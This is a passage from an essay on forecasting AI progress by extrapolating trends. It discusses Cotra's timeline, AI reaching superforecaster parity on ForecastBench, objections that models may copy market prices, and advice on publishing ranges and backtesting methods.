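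Cotra's forecast now looks much too late, although nobody can score it until the kind of AI it describes exists. The main error was assuming that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more effective each year, while later estimates were near 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one.

Suppose a developer needs a million times more effective computing power, and the physical supply doubles every year. Reaching that level takes about 14 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, but less than eight if they improve by 200% a year. Extending both trends carefully would not correct for using the wrong rate for one of them.

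A reader at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's forecast. The reader thought that if a higher rate of algorithmic progress had produced a shockingly early date, she might have adjusted something else until the forecast looked respectable. The reader noted that she later shortened the forecast by making about five changes, none of which was simply to raise that rate. Alexander disagreed, saying that Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available and that, although she had rounded its figure down, rounding up would still have given a date that was far too late.

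A single study was weak evidence for a rate that affected the result so strongly. Using a range of rates would have shown readers how much earlier the date could be, whichever explanation is right.

### A line to the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI on questions about future events. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The best scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

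People surveyed by the same institute expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median dates of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and that one, built by Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. The straight-line extrapolation had predicted parity about four months too late. The actual date was well inside its range, and its estimate was much closer than any group's median forecast.

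Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes what this means in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. Normally they discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams usually do better than individuals. Good Judgment also says that many questions depend on looking up data, and that AI may be copying the market prices it receives with some questions. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

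In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the last objection. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they had received, and none was clearly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so access to prices did not give AI an advantage over them. But a system with access to the price could score well without being very good at forecasting by itself. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 on an index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%.

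The extrapolation therefore predicted the benchmark well, but the broader claim that AI forecasts as well as the best people needs other evidence. Some came in September, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported that an AI came third in the latest completed contest and that Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer contest, then under way.

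The same trend cannot continue for long. If AI's score kept improving by 0.016 a year, it would go from the superforecasters' score to a perfect zero in about five years, but a perfect score is impossible because some events are unpredictable. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the limit to be close to human level, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. We cannot tell from the trend up to parity whether they are right.

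### How to extrapolate honestly

A forecaster extending an AI trend should publish a range that includes both uncertainty about the rate and the scatter around the line, which grows with distance as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. In Cotra's case, fitting METR's old results starting from 2019, 2023 and 2024 would have given forecasts of 18, 23 and 51 hours, before allowing for any error in the five-hour starting point. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, below the highest of these. Publishing all three would have shown readers that the starting date affected the forecast more than any detail of the fit.

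The forecaster should also say in advance how to score the result. For time horizons, this means deciding whether cheating counts as failure and what to do if AI solves nearly all the tasks. Anyone forecasting jobs or automated research should state the extra assumptions separately and say how uncertain each one is.

Before publishing, a forecaster should test the method on later results that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this with eight types of curve. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated the test. It also checked whether removing one result, or a short run of them, changed which curve did best. This guards against choosing a steep curve because of one exceptional model.

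METR's revised figures allow a simple version of the test. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about two hours in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have given 5.3 hours by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and doubling every four months would have given 10.8. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, much closer to the faster rate. But the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result cannot rule out the slower rate.
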